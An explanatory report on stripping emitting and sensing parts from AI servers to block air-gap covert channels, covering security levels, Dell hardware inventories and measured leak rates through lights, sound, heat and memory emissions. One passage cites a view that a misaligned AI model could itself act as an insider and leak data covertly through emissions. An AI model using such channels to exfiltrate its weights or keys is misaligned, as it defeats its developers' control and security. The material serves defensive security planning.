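# Removing radios, speakers, microphones and indicator lights from AI servers

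## Why would anyone remove parts from an AI server?

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers that hold thousands of servers, also called nodes. An AI node usually has several accelerators (chips such as GPUs or TPUs that do the arithmetic of a neural network), along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Most nodes also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors and controls the server even when the main processors are off. A technician can use it to restart a crashed node from another building.

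A server may have parts that can send or sense signals, such as indicator lights, a small speaker, temperature sensors, or a radio. Most are there for the convenience of the people who maintain the machine. On a machine that holds valuable secrets, they could also let data leave or commands arrive without passing through a network cable. A buyer can ask the manufacturer to leave these parts out, or can remove them after delivery. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) recommended this to AI companies that expect attacks from state intelligence services. Its list for the machines that store a model includes the camera, speakers, audio board, Wi-Fi module and antennas.

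### The air gap

The advice makes most sense for machines behind an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. These machines can still exchange data with each other. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, describes an air-gapped network that may span several sites joined by encrypted links, with no connection to anything else.

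An air gap stops attackers who work only over the internet, but it has a poor record against those who find another way in. The security company ESET, cited by RAND, counted 17 malware frameworks that reached air-gapped networks on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. In 2008, the malware Agent.btz got into the US Department of Defense from a USB device that had been lying in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. One expert told RAND that classified networks with automated tests for leaks to the internet had about 300 unintended communications a year.

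Once malware is inside, it must get the data out. According to RAND, this also usually happens over USB drives. An attacker who can use USB drives has little need to send data through an indicator light. Speakers, lights and radios start to matter once the operator has closed the easier routes, for example by sealing the USB ports and controlling every drive that leaves the building.

### Covert channels and emanations

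A covert channel is a path by which malicious software deliberately sends data through something not meant for communication. An emanation is a signal that equipment gives off unintentionally while it works. Ross Anderson makes the same distinction between deliberate and accidental leaks in the chapter *Side Channels* of the textbook *Security Engineering* (2020). An attacker must get malicious software or hardware into the server to use a covert channel, but can exploit an emanation just by picking it up from outside.

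Spies have long exploited emanations from electronic equipment. In 1960, scientists in the British security service noticed that enciphered traffic from the French embassy in London carried a faint trace of the original text, and they built equipment to recover it. In 2006, a Dutch group showed that it could eavesdrop from several tens of meters away on the type of voting machine that collected 90% of the country's ballots.

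The same physical effect can leak data unintentionally or be used to send it deliberately. Anderson recalls a school computer center in 1972 where emanations from an IBM 1401 made a nearby radio whistle, and the whistle changed with the data. A schoolmate then turned the computer into a transmitter by writing a program that made it play a tune on the radio. Malware can likewise make a modern air-gapped machine transmit to a receiver hidden nearby. Anderson cites a 1995 television documentary that reported that the CIA used such software in economic espionage.

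Removing parts does little against electromagnetic emanations. Processors, power supplies and cables radiate because they carry changing currents, and a server can't run without them. The IBM 1401, for example, emitted radio signals without having a radio transmitter. The usual remedies are shielding and distance.

It is hard to judge how much this kind of eavesdropping happens in practice. NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s onward, but Anderson writes that after the Cold War people began to realize that there had usually been nobody listening. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked also suggested that it was rare. The main American target was the United Nations missions in New York, and even there the US used it only against the handful of countries whose computers it could not compromise with malware. The technique is rare because easier ones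 work, but an AI data center that blocks the easier ones becomes the kind of target it is used against.

### What a covert channel needs

Three things have to be in place for a covert channel to work across an air gap:

- a sender inside, meaning malicious software or hardware that can reach the data;
- a part that can emit a signal the sender controls;
- a receiver within range.

If any one of them is missing, the channel fails, and each calls for a different defense.

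The sender is usually malware that came in on a drive, in a software update or from a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues think it could also be the AI model itself. They treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as an insider threat, and they think advanced models might be able to use electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly, though they cite no case of it. The main defense against any sender is to control what software runs. On machines with direct access to the model, Thiergart and colleagues would allow only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature.

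The receiver might be a neighboring computer with an internet connection, a phone in somebody's pocket, or a planted device. Guards, shielding and bans on electronics all help defend against such receivers, but bans tend not to last. Anderson reports that many organizations tried to ban mobile phones and most gave up. Even the Royal Navy eventually let sailors keep their phones on board, because too many sailors were leaving.

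Removing parts only reduces the number of ways that malware on a server can send a signal. The malware can still read everything it could read before, and the phone in the aisle can still pick up signals. But the protection does not depend on anybody's behavior. Software cannot turn a missing speaker back on, and the speaker is still missing when someone forgets to leave a phone at the door. However, a server contains other emitters that it cannot run without. Among the covert channels that RAND lists, one used a computer's internal speaker, but another used a drive cable as a radio transmitter and a third used the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory.

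### Commands from outside

Signals can also travel inward. Almost half of the air-gap malware that ESET studied could receive commands as well as send data. This is very useful to attackers, because they can send the malware new instructions as they learn more instead of having to decide in advance what it should look for.

Such instructions could arrive through microphones, sensors or radios, and removing these parts closes those routes. Anderson describes an experiment in which Kevin Fu and colleagues gave commands to home voice assistants from tens of meters away by pointing a laser at their microphones. The result applies only partly to servers, because a voice assistant waits for commands by design, whereas a microphone in a server is useful only to an attacker who already has software on the server listening to it.

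A radio is the more worrying part because it has its own software, which processes whatever it receives. An attacker could use a flaw in that software to gain a first foothold without any malware already on the machine. RAND also considers it important to reduce a machine's means of communication even when there are no relevant devices in the room, because doing so hinders an intruder who physically reaches the machine.

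### What there is to steal

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centers that train frontier models as an unprecedented concentration of value, and names state actors and sophisticated insiders as the threat. The assets differ enormously in size, which largely determines whether each could be stolen through a slow channel.

The largest secrets on an AI server are the model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. A thief who has them needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model without restrictions. Weights take up terabytes. Anderson notes that designers of classified systems used to consider it a good result to limit a covert channel to one bit per second. At that rate, leaking a single terabyte would take about 250,000 years. RAND warns that a compressed copy of the weights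 can perform well and that even a quarter of them might provide dangerous capabilities, but leaking a hundredth as much data would still take 2,500 years. According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to leak full weights this way.

A cryptographic key, by contrast, is small enough to leak through a very slow channel. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes. The thief would also need the encrypted weights or a system that accepts the key. Thiergart and colleagues propose that operators move large transfers between protected sites on encrypted physical media. Somebody who copied one of those drives and later received the key over a covert channel would have the model. The possibility of combining a copied drive with a key leaked through a speaker or light seems to be the strongest reason to care about such parts. Good key storage would reduce this risk. The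 draft standard calls for accelerators that keep keys where the rest of the server cannot read them, so malware on the server's main processors would have no key to send. Current commercial accelerators do not yet meet all of the standard's requirements.

Research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, fall in between. They are valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also compact. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about four and a half hours to send at one bit per second. But the experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.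 An employee who talks is probably a much bigger risk to this kind of secret than any part on a circuit board.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether an operator should worry about any of this depends on who is likely to attack. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can likely stop. It consulted experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to draw up a benchmark set of measures for each level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

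| Level | Attacker | What RAND's benchmark adds on emitting parts and stray devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nothing specific |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Nothing specific |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Removal of speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and similar parts; no phones or laptops near the machines |
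| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Physical removal or disabling of those parts, instead of a software setting; frequent inspection of every device |

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level. RAND defines it cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack effort comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

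Removing parts therefore belongs to security levels that most AI companies have not reached. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, but it has since become more optimistic about sites that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for such sites that operators could build today with proven technology if they accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

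The experts behind the 2024 benchmarks disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending on the next, except for measures that take years to put in place. Hardware may well fall under that exception, since a company that wants servers without certain parts has to tell the manufacturer before it builds them.

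### Declared parts and hidden parts

"No radio in the server" can mean that the server lacks the radio its maker would normally have fitted, or that nobody has secretly added one. The radio the maker would normally fit is a declared part, listed on the bill of materials (the list of every part that goes into a product). The maker can depopulate it, which means leaving it off a board that has a place for it. No purchase order can guarantee that nobody has secretly added a radio.

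In 1984 American investigators discovered sixteen bugs inside IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. Each bug stored eight key presses and then transmitted them in a burst. According to Anderson, the bugs were implants, so ordering typewriters without unnecessary parts would not have made the embassy any safer. Finding hidden parts takes inspection, which RAND lists as a separate measure. At SL5, staff examine each device, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Tools for finding bugs in a room are of limited use here because a server is full of legitimate electronics. One common detector sends out a weak radio signal and picks up the response of hidden electronics, but Anderson notes that it is not much help when the bug is in or near legitimate equipment.

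A chip that the bill of materials lists for another purpose may have a built-in radio. The maker has declared the chip, so a buyer can refuse it, but only if somebody reads the chip's data sheet and notices the radio.

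## Which radios, speakers, microphones, sensors and lights do AI servers contain?

The large servers that companies use to train AI models contain many lights and sensors, but Dell, a major supplier, lists no radio, speaker or microphone for its current eight-GPU flagship. Radios appear in some of Dell's smaller GPU servers, in desk-side AI machines and in the equipment around the racks. RAND's list of parts to remove, which includes a camera, speakers and a Wi-Fi module, suits an office computer better than a large AI server.

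Dell's PowerEdge XE9780 is a good example of a current AI server. It holds eight NVIDIA GPUs and two Intel processors in a case 44 centimeters high, and it weighs about 160 kilograms. Dell (2025) describes its panels, cards, power supplies and fans in a technical guide. The table below combines that guide with Dell's documents on similar servers. The guide is less detailed than a bill of materials and might not mention a small buzzer on a board, so a buyer should still ask the manufacturer about anything marked "not listed".

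| Part | Location | Purpose | Dell's large GPU servers (XE series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and locator lights | Front panel, sometimes also the back | Show faults; help a technician find the machine | Standard |
| Drive lights | Each drive | Show drive faults | Standard |
| Network lights | Network ports | Show link speed and traffic | Standard |
| Power supply lights | Each power supply | Show whether power is present | Standard |
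| GPU fan lights | GPU fans | Show fan faults | Standard on several models |
| Small text screen | Front cover | Shows status and menus | Optional on some models |
| Temperature sensors | Processors, memory, cards, drives, air inlet | Control the fans | Standard |
| Power and current sensors | Power supplies, main board | Measure and limit power use | Standard |
| Fan-speed sensors | Each fan | Detect slow, failed or missing fans | Standard |
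| Case-opening switch | Inside the case | Records that somebody opened the server | Listed for most models |
| Leak sensors | Liquid-cooling system | Detect escaping coolant | For liquid-cooled models |
| Vibration sensor | Hard drives | Steadies the read head | Absent, because the drives are solid-state |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Front panel of some other Dell servers | Management from a phone | Not listed |
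| Speaker or buzzer | Main board or storage card | Signals faults by sound | Not listed |
| Microphone or camera | None | None | Not listed |

### Lights

Lights are by far the most numerous parts that can send a signal to the outside. If each of the XE9780's 15 GPU fans, 12 power supplies and up to 16 drives has one light, the server has up to 43, not counting those on the front panel and network ports. Ten thousand such servers with all their drives installed would have more than 400,000.

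Most of the lights indicate faults. On the R670, a smaller general-purpose server, the main front light is solid blue when the machine is healthy and blinks amber when something has failed (Dell, 2025). Other machines have a separate light for each kind of fault. Arista's *Series Status Indicators*, which covers an appliance with Dell's management controller, describes separate lights for electrical, memory and expansion card faults.

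Other lights help technicians find a machine. Dell's XE7740, a server that takes up to eight large GPU cards, has a button on the front that makes a light on the back blink, so that a technician who walks around the row can find the same server (Dell, 2026). Operators can usually also switch on such a locator light remotely. Holding the button for more than 15 seconds restarts the BMC, so a buyer who asks Dell to leave out the whole assembly would also lose this way of restarting it.

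Network lights are unusual because they show the server's activity as well as its condition. On one Dell server, they show whether the port is running at full speed and whether it is sending or receiving data. An administrator can also use the same light as a locator through the network card's configuration software.

Software controls at least some of the fault lights too. In 2025, the GPU fan lights on the XE7740 and its sister model, the XE7745, stayed green when a fan had failed instead of blinking amber. Dell planned to fix the problem with an update to the BMC's software, according to its support article *PowerEdge*, and told customers to check the fans through the BMC in the meantime. The BMC can therefore change what a light shows and give operators the same information over the network.

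Some servers also have a small text screen. Dell offers one in the front cover of the XE9680 but lists only plain and security covers for its successor, the XE9780. Both machines have a video output for a technician's monitor.

### Sensors

Most of the sensors help protect the server from heat and electrical faults. The XE9780 measures the temperature of its processors, memory, drives and network card, and of the air coming in at the front. The BMC uses these readings to set fan speeds.

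Oxide, which builds complete racks of general-purpose servers, has published its engineers' reasoning about how a server should manage heat. A small controller separate from the main processors reads the temperatures and adjusts the fans. If the fans cannot keep every chip below its maximum temperature, the controller cuts the main power. Oxide uses a separate controller because the server needs protection from heat even when its main processors have crashed.

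The main processor, many expansion cards and many memory modules have built-in temperature sensors, so a buyer cannot have these left off the board. Oxide's engineers considered ignoring the sensors in the memory modules and placing separate ones on the main board beside the modules, but expected those to be less accurate. They also considered doing without memory temperature readings, which would have made cooling somewhat less precise and less efficient.

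Fan-speed sensors measure how fast each fan turns and let the controller detect whether a fan is present. Some servers will not run without that information. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780* support article warns that the server may not power on if several fans are missing or undetected, so removing the fan-speed signals could prevent a server from starting. If a technician pulls out a GPU fan while the server is running, they have 30 seconds to put one back.

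Current and voltage sensors let the BMC track how much power the server uses and detect a failing power supply. Dell says its power readings are accurate to within 1%, compared with an industry standard of 5%. The readings vary with the work the processors are doing, so they reveal more about that work than room temperature does.

The case-opening switch is a security measure because it lets the BMC record that somebody has lifted the cover, perhaps to add a part. Dell's *PowerEdge XE series* spec sheet covers ten large GPU servers and lists some form of intrusion detection for eight of them. An operator worried about hidden devices would want to keep this switch.

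Liquid-cooled servers need leak detection too. Dell's most expensive BMC license includes leak detection and monitoring of the GPUs' own sensors, according to the company's *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* (2020, updated March 2026). This license is the default on the XE servers.

A vibration sensor is probably the closest thing to a microphone a server might contain. Some hard drives use one to compensate for shaking from fans and neighboring drives, which can push the read head off its track. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so they do not need one. All ten servers on Dell's sheet use solid-state drives, but storage servers elsewhere in a data center may well use hard drives.

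### Speakers, microphones and radios

The XE9780 has a simple video chip, so a technician can plug in a monitor. Dell lists no audio hardware for the server, and the technician's work doesn't require sound.

Buzzers are harder to rule out. Some server boards from other manufacturers have one that beeps when the machine fails to start, and some storage controller cards have one that sounds when a drive fails. The XE9780 doesn't have the second kind because its drives connect directly, without a storage controller card, but the older XE9680 can have such a card. A buyer should ask about buzzers specifically, since a buzzer costs very little and is usually silent.

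Wi-Fi would be of little use for the server's main work. Dell offers network cards for the XE9780 that run at up to 400 gigabits per second, hundreds of times faster than a typical Wi-Fi connection. The cards come from Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA, and all of them use cables. The guide lists several cards with the port type "BT", which here means BASE-T, a kind of wired Ethernet, not Bluetooth.

Someone can add a radio to a server that arrives without one. The XE9780 has a USB port inside the case, and a USB Wi-Fi adapter can be smaller than a thumbnail. Anyone left alone with the machine for a few minutes could plug one in out of sight. The case-opening switch might record that the case was opened, but that would help only if the operator checked the log.

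### Rack-scale and open designs

Some AI systems spread these parts across a whole rack. NVIDIA's NVL72 systems join 72 GPUs in one rack, with 18 trays for computing and nine for the switches that connect the GPUs. Power supplies sit on shelves that serve the entire rack. Liquid carries away most of the heat, so the trays rely less on fans. The GPUs communicate over copper cables inside the rack, so a radio has no obvious use there. The trays still have BMCs, sensors and status lights.

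Dell's XE9785L has a similar layout. It fits a rack measured in the units of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware. Its liquid-cooled node holds eight GPUs and is 14 centimeters high, about a third the height of the XE9780. The node has 12 fans instead of 20 and no front cover, and it draws power from a shared shelf with six power supplies.

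Moving the power supplies out of the node also moves their lights and current sensors, so a buyer's request has to cover the power shelf and cooling equipment as well as the node. Fewer fans and power supplies probably mean fewer lights overall, although OCP specifications require some additional lights.

Even the XE9780, which is not a rack-scale design, has a slot for an OCP-standard network card. Ordinary and open designs therefore share some parts, so the label "open" is a poor guide to which lights and sensors a server contains.

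### Dell's Quick Sync 2

The clearest example of a radio in a server is Quick Sync 2, an optional module that lets a technician manage a Dell server from a phone. Dell introduced the first version in 2014 as a front cover with a very short-range radio that worked only with Android phones. Quick Sync 2 combines Bluetooth and Wi-Fi and also works with iPhones. *Understanding Quick Sync 2 for Dell EMC PowerEdge 14th Gen Servers* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) explains how it operates.

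The technician presses a button on the front of the server. The module then broadcasts a Bluetooth signal, which an app on the phone detects. The module limits the signal's range to about a meter until the technician logs in, after which the range is typically ten meters. Wi-Fi turns on only for tasks that need a faster connection, such as watching a video of the last crash or operating the server's screen remotely. The module encrypts the traffic and creates a new Wi-Fi password each time.

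A phone connected in this way can read the server's health, logs and list of components. With the right login, it has nearly full control of the server. It can change the BMC's main password, choose which device the server starts from, restart the machine, and alter the settings for USB ports and Secure Boot, which checks that startup software is genuine. The technician can type the login details or scan a code on the server's slide-out label.

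Dell lets an administrator limit the module to reading information, turn off only the Wi-Fi, or disable the module completely. The module can also switch itself off after a period of inactivity, which the administrator sets between two minutes and an hour. These are all settings in the management software, and changing one of them lets anyone nearby with a phone read the server's health, inventory and logs without a password. Malhotra and colleagues compare this access to what a passerby could already read on the older front cover or a text screen.

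In 2018, Dell offered the wireless module on at least 11 rack servers, one tower server and a chassis for blade servers. It later offered the module on two servers designed to hold GPU cards, the R750xa and its successor, the R760xa. The manuals for both show it as an option on the left control panel. The radio on the R760xa stays off until somebody presses the button. Dell limits the module to certain configurations of the R7525.

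Dell probably does not offer the Quick Sync module on its larger XE servers, though each piece of evidence for this is weak alone. Dell's 2025 sheet does not list Quick Sync among the management features of any of its ten XE models. In the XE9780 guide, Dell marks "Mobility" as unsupported for both the XE9780 and the XE9680. It does not define the term, which probably refers to management from a phone. The contents of Dell's XE9680 manual include a section for each kind of indicator light but none for Quick Sync.

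Dell's documents are less clear about whether its newest general-purpose servers can include Quick Sync. In the R670 guide, Dell says that the left control panel comes either blank or with USB and video ports, but a picture there shows the panel "with optional Quick Sync 2.0". A comparison table lists Quick Sync for the older R660 but not for the R670. Dell's 2026 licensing guide still includes Quick Sync in every license for the current BMC. The picture and the license entry may be left over from earlier models, but a buyer who needs to be certain would need written confirmation for the exact model and configuration.

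Dell sells the module as a separate item, so it should be easy to order a server without it. Avaya's *Left control panel view* notes that the wireless option is unavailable on its Solutions Platform 130, which it builds on the R640, a model for which Dell offered the module. Technicians lose little without the module, since they can connect a laptop to the BMC with a USB cable. The main risk is probably that an ordinary server, used for storage or administration in the same room as the GPUs, arrives with the module by accident. Someone could also add the module later, because Dell allows customers to install it themselves after shutting down the server.

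### Desk-side AI machines

RAND's list fits desk-side machines much better. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Apple's Mac Studio, which many people use to run open-weight models, has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a built-in speaker. A laptop also has a microphone and a camera.

Desktop AI machines such as the DGX Spark have radios so that their owners can connect a keyboard or join an office network without a cable. But a developer may use one to test the same model that runs in the data center. The DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a fairly large model. If an operator removes every radio from its servers and then copies the weights to a desktop machine that still has them, the desktop copy is unprotected.

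Manufacturers also have less reason to offer desktop computers without radios. A company that buys thousands of servers can negotiate over the parts, while someone who buys ten desktops usually gets the standard model. The practical choices are then to remove the radio after delivery, if the design allows it, or to keep the computers away from sensitive AI models.

### Equipment around the servers

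Other devices in the server room can also have radios, speakers or sensors. Manufacturers sell wireless temperature and humidity sensors for racks, so the operator doesn't have to run a cable to each one. Backup power supplies and cooling units commonly have audible alarms. The power strips in a rack often measure the current to each outlet, and these measurements can show how hard a server is working even when the server's own sensors can't be read.

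Asset tags range from harmless to fairly powerful. The XE9780's slide-out tag is a printed label and emits nothing. A passive radio tag has no battery and replies only when a nearby reader powers it. An active tag has a battery and transmits on its own at regular intervals so that the operator can locate each machine. An active tag on a server would bring back the kind of transmitter the buyer had paid to avoid, although malware on the server could not use the tag unless it had some connection to the server.

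Some data centers also receive radio signals on purpose, because precise clocks often take the time from navigation satellites. In 2021, Meta released through OCP a design for an expansion card with a satellite receiver. The card normally goes into a dedicated time server, not a GPU server. It cannot transmit, but it processes signals from outside, so an air-gapped site would have to decide whether to trust it.

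Remote consoles deserve the most attention because they connect directly to the servers. A remote console plugs into a computer's video and USB ports and lets someone operate the computer over a network as if sitting in front of it. Large servers rarely need one because the BMC does the same job, but small servers and desktop machines often do.

In 2025, the Slovenian security researcher Matej Kovačič reported finding a tiny microphone in the NanoKVM, a cheap remote console from the Chinese company Sipeed. The console doesn't need sound, but its software included standard tools for recording audio. Kovačič showed that the microphone worked, so anyone who took control of the console could have listened to the room.

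The microphone seems to be there for a fairly innocent reason. Sipeed built the NanoKVM around the LicheeRV Nano, a general-purpose board that includes a microphone and that Sipeed also sells separately. Kovačič reported no evidence that anyone had used the microphone to eavesdrop. Sipeed's documentation for the board mentioned it, but buyers of the console had little reason to read that documentation, and many had presumably put a microphone next to their servers without knowing.

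I expect unneeded parts to come from reused boards more often than from deliberate sabotage. Small manufacturers reuse boards to save money, and those boards include parts that the new product does not need. Chips with a built-in radio can also end up in products that do not need one. A buyer should therefore ask for the bill of materials of every board in a product, including boards that the manufacturer bought from other companies.

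### Trackers hidden in shipments

A bill of materials does not list parts added after the server leaves the factory. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips to catch companies illegally sending the chips to China. The report cited unnamed people with knowledge of the practice and said the authorities had targeted only shipments they considered suspicious.

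Most of the trackers were apparently in the packaging, but one source described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Dell told Reuters that it was not aware of any government program to put trackers in its shipments.

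A tracker has to transmit to report its location, so if the account is right, some AI servers have contained radios that their manufacturer had not listed and their buyer had not ordered. Nothing indicates that these trackers could read data from the servers, and a company that buys directly from a manufacturer for use in the United States is an unlikely target. But a foreign intelligence service that gained access to a warehouse could hide a device in the same way. The resellers found some of the trackers, which suggests that opening and inspecting servers on delivery is worthwhile, although nobody knows how many they missed.

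## What does removing each part stop, and what can still leak?

Removing a radio, speaker or light stops malware from sending data through that part. The malware can still try to send data through the memory, fans or power supply, which a server needs to run. One of the fastest published covert channels used only the memory of a desktop computer.

The experiments show what is possible under favorable conditions. Nearly all used desktop computers in offices or laboratories, and many come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. None of those described here used an AI server in a working data center. The closest is a server rack test at Southern Methodist University (SMU) that sent data at one bit per second.

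| Removed part | Closes fully | Only weakens | Does not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, in both directions | Radio signals as a whole | Radio waves from memory and cables |
| Speaker or buzzer | Tones from that speaker | Sound as a whole | Noise from fans, hard drives and power supplies |
| Microphone | Commands sent by sound, if no speaker or headphones remain | Commands sent by sound, if some do remain | Phones and other recorders in the room |
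| Every light on the server | Light signals from that server | Light signals from the room as a whole | Lights on switches, power shelves and other equipment |
| Separate temperature sensors | Nothing | Commands sent by heat | Sensors inside processors, memory and drives |
| Power sensors | Malware's access to those readings | Nothing that anyone has demonstrated | Meters elsewhere on the same circuit |

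### Radios

A Wi-Fi or Bluetooth radio is built to send data, so malware that controls one needs no unusual technique. A radio is also the only one of these parts that could plausibly transmit a whole model. At 100 megabits per second, a modest speed for modern Wi-Fi, sending a trillion parameters of one byte each would take about 22 hours. The fastest light controlled by malware in the experiments below sent data 25,000 times slower.

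Removing the radio stops data from leaking through it and stops attackers from reaching the server through flaws in the radio's software. Other parts still give off radio waves, but those signals carry data much more slowly and usually fade within a few meters. Since large AI servers rarely have a radio, most of the benefit comes from checking the smaller servers and desk-side machines around them.

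### Speakers and microphones

The small speaker on a computer's main board is the closest match to the buzzers on some server boards. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment with such a speaker sent up to 20 bits per second to a microphone. The fastest sound channel compared in *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) reached 230 bits per second, using ordinary computer speakers and pitches too high for people to hear.

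In 2013, Hanspach and Goetz used sound to send 20 bits per second between computers 19.7 meters apart. Any device with a microphone can be the receiver. *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch, which a ban on phones alone would not cover. Noise from hundreds of server fans would probably make reception harder than in an office, though it may interfere less with very high pitches.

A microphone in a server would let commands in as sound. Removing it is not enough if a speaker remains, because some speakers can also work as microphones. In 2018, Guri and colleagues received 10 to 166 bits per second this way, using unpowered speakers and headphones. Removing the speaker, the microphone and the audio board together closes this route.

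Removing a server's speakers and microphones does not stop someone from recording it with a microphone outside the server. Computers make faint high-pitched noises as their power use changes, even without a speaker. In 2013, a team that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir used an external microphone to recover encryption keys from such noises. The case appears in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

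### Lights

In *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations*, Loughry and Umphress (2002) examined 164 indicator lights on 39 devices. Most revealed little, such as whether the device was on or roughly how busy it was. But 14 of the devices had a light that flickered with every bit of data passing through, so anyone who recorded the light could read the data.

Most of these 14 were modems and similar equipment. Loughry and Umphress recovered data at up to 56,000 bits per second and could read some lights from at least 20 meters away in their laboratory. They also found a manual for an encryption device, a type banks used for wire transfers, with a diagram that showed the lights connected to the unencrypted side. None of this required malware, so these leaks were emanations rather than covert channels.

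AI servers probably don't leak data through the normal flicker of their indicator lights. None of the network cards or disk drives that Loughry and Umphress surveyed did, and neither did the disk array of a Compaq server. A likely reason, which they found in the data sheet for one set of network chips, is that the chips keep the light on for at least several milliseconds so that people can see it. A 400-gigabit network card sends more than a billion bits in three milliseconds, so a light that stays on that long cannot show them one by one.

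Malware makes lights more dangerous because it can choose when they turn on. Loughry and Umphress suggested studying drive and network lights as covert channels, and Guri's group later did so. In 2017, the group sent 4,000 bits per second through a hard drive's activity light, the fastest result for any light in Zhan and colleagues' comparison. *xLED*, also from 2017, reported 10 to more than 1,000 bits per second per light on switches and routers.

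In *ETHERLED*, Guri (2022) reports that data can be read from the lights on network cards at tens to hundreds of meters. Guri lists servers among the devices at risk but tested desktop PCs and laptops. Reading the lights from that far away also requires a clear view of them, which someone outside a windowless building does not have.

A camera inside the building is a more likely receiver. Zhan and colleagues doubt that attackers often get a camera in view of a highly secure machine, but data centers have security cameras in the aisles, and an attacker who controls one that can see the machine does not have to plant another. Guri points out that in 2021 hackers got into some 150,000 security cameras in hospitals, schools, police departments and other organizations.

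However, an ordinary camera that takes 30 pictures per second cannot normally follow a light that carries 4,000 bits per second, so the attacker would need a faster sensor or a slower signal. At ten bits per second, sending a 256-bit key would still take less than half a minute.

Removing lights closes this channel only if the buyer removes every light on the server, including those on the power supplies and network cards, which often come from other suppliers. If malware controls even one remaining light, it can still leak a short secret. Opaque covers and electronic filters are cheaper alternatives. The lights on network switches also need to be removed, covered or filtered, since the results in *xLED* came from that kind of equipment.

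### Sensors

Temperature sensors can act as receivers. *BitWhisper* (Guri and colleagues, 2015) used the heat of one office desktop to send one to eight bits per hour to the sensors of another, up to 40 centimeters away. In one demonstration, a command sent this way made the second computer aim and fire a toy rocket launcher.

At eight bits per hour, sending a 256-bit key by heat would take 32 hours, so heat is more useful for short commands such as "start" or "stop". It can also carry replies, because each computer can both warm its neighbor and measure the temperature.

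Servers in a rack are closer together than the desktops were, which should help an attacker. But their fans push air quickly from front to back, liquid carries away much of the heat in newer systems, and the temperature changes with the workload. The attacker would also need a neighboring computer with an outside connection. If every server in the rack is on the same air-gapped network, sending data to the next one doesn't get it out of that network.

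Removing sensors can weaken this heat channel but not close it, because the readings that responded to a neighbor's heat in BitWhisper included processor temperature and fan speed, and a server needs both. Keeping other networks' computers out of the rack would be more effective. The cooling system also needs protection, since Mirsky, Guri and Elovici showed in 2017 that an attacker who controls a building's air conditioning can use it to send commands to the computers inside.

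### Ordinary parts can transmit too

The main objection to removing parts is that many of the remaining ones can also send signals. Zhan and colleagues made a desktop computer transmit data using radio waves from its memory. They received 300,000 bits per second with less than 1% errors when the antenna was close to the machine, 75 times the rate of the drive light, and 100,000 bits per second in the next office, behind 15 centimeters of concrete. The malware needed no administrator rights, and the receiver was cheap.

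Zhan and colleagues could use the signal only up to about three meters from a computer with a metal case, but more than eight meters away when they replaced one metal panel with glass. They tested Dell office desktops with two memory modules each, of a type now long out of date. An AI server has far more memory and usually stands among many similar machines, so its signal might be stronger, but its neighbors' signals would interfere with it.

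Laboratories do not always reproduce each other's results. Zhan and colleagues also tested GSMem, an earlier memory channel from Guri's group. On one desktop, they measured 4.7% errors at 1,000 bits per second, compared with 0.087% in the original experiment. They think their cheaper radio and noisier surroundings were probably responsible. Behind the wall, 38% of the bits were wrong at that speed, while random guessing would get 50% wrong.

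Accelerators also emit radio waves. *Kraken* (2026) measured those from a gaming GPU at 25 centimeters, and through glass at one meter. The aim was to extract a model's weights from these emissions alone, without malware. The GPU's memory radiated much more strongly than its core.

The table below lists channels that would still work if every radio, speaker, microphone and light were removed. Most of the rates come from comparisons by Zhan and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues.

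| Part that sends | Receiver | Distance | Highest rate (bits per second) | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Radio receiver | Close to the machine | 300,000 | Office desktops |
| Power supply load | Sensor on the power line | Same building | 1,000 | Ordinary computers |
| USB data lines | Radio receiver | About 9 m | 640 | Ordinary computers |
| Video cable | Phone | 7 m | 480 | Ordinary computers |
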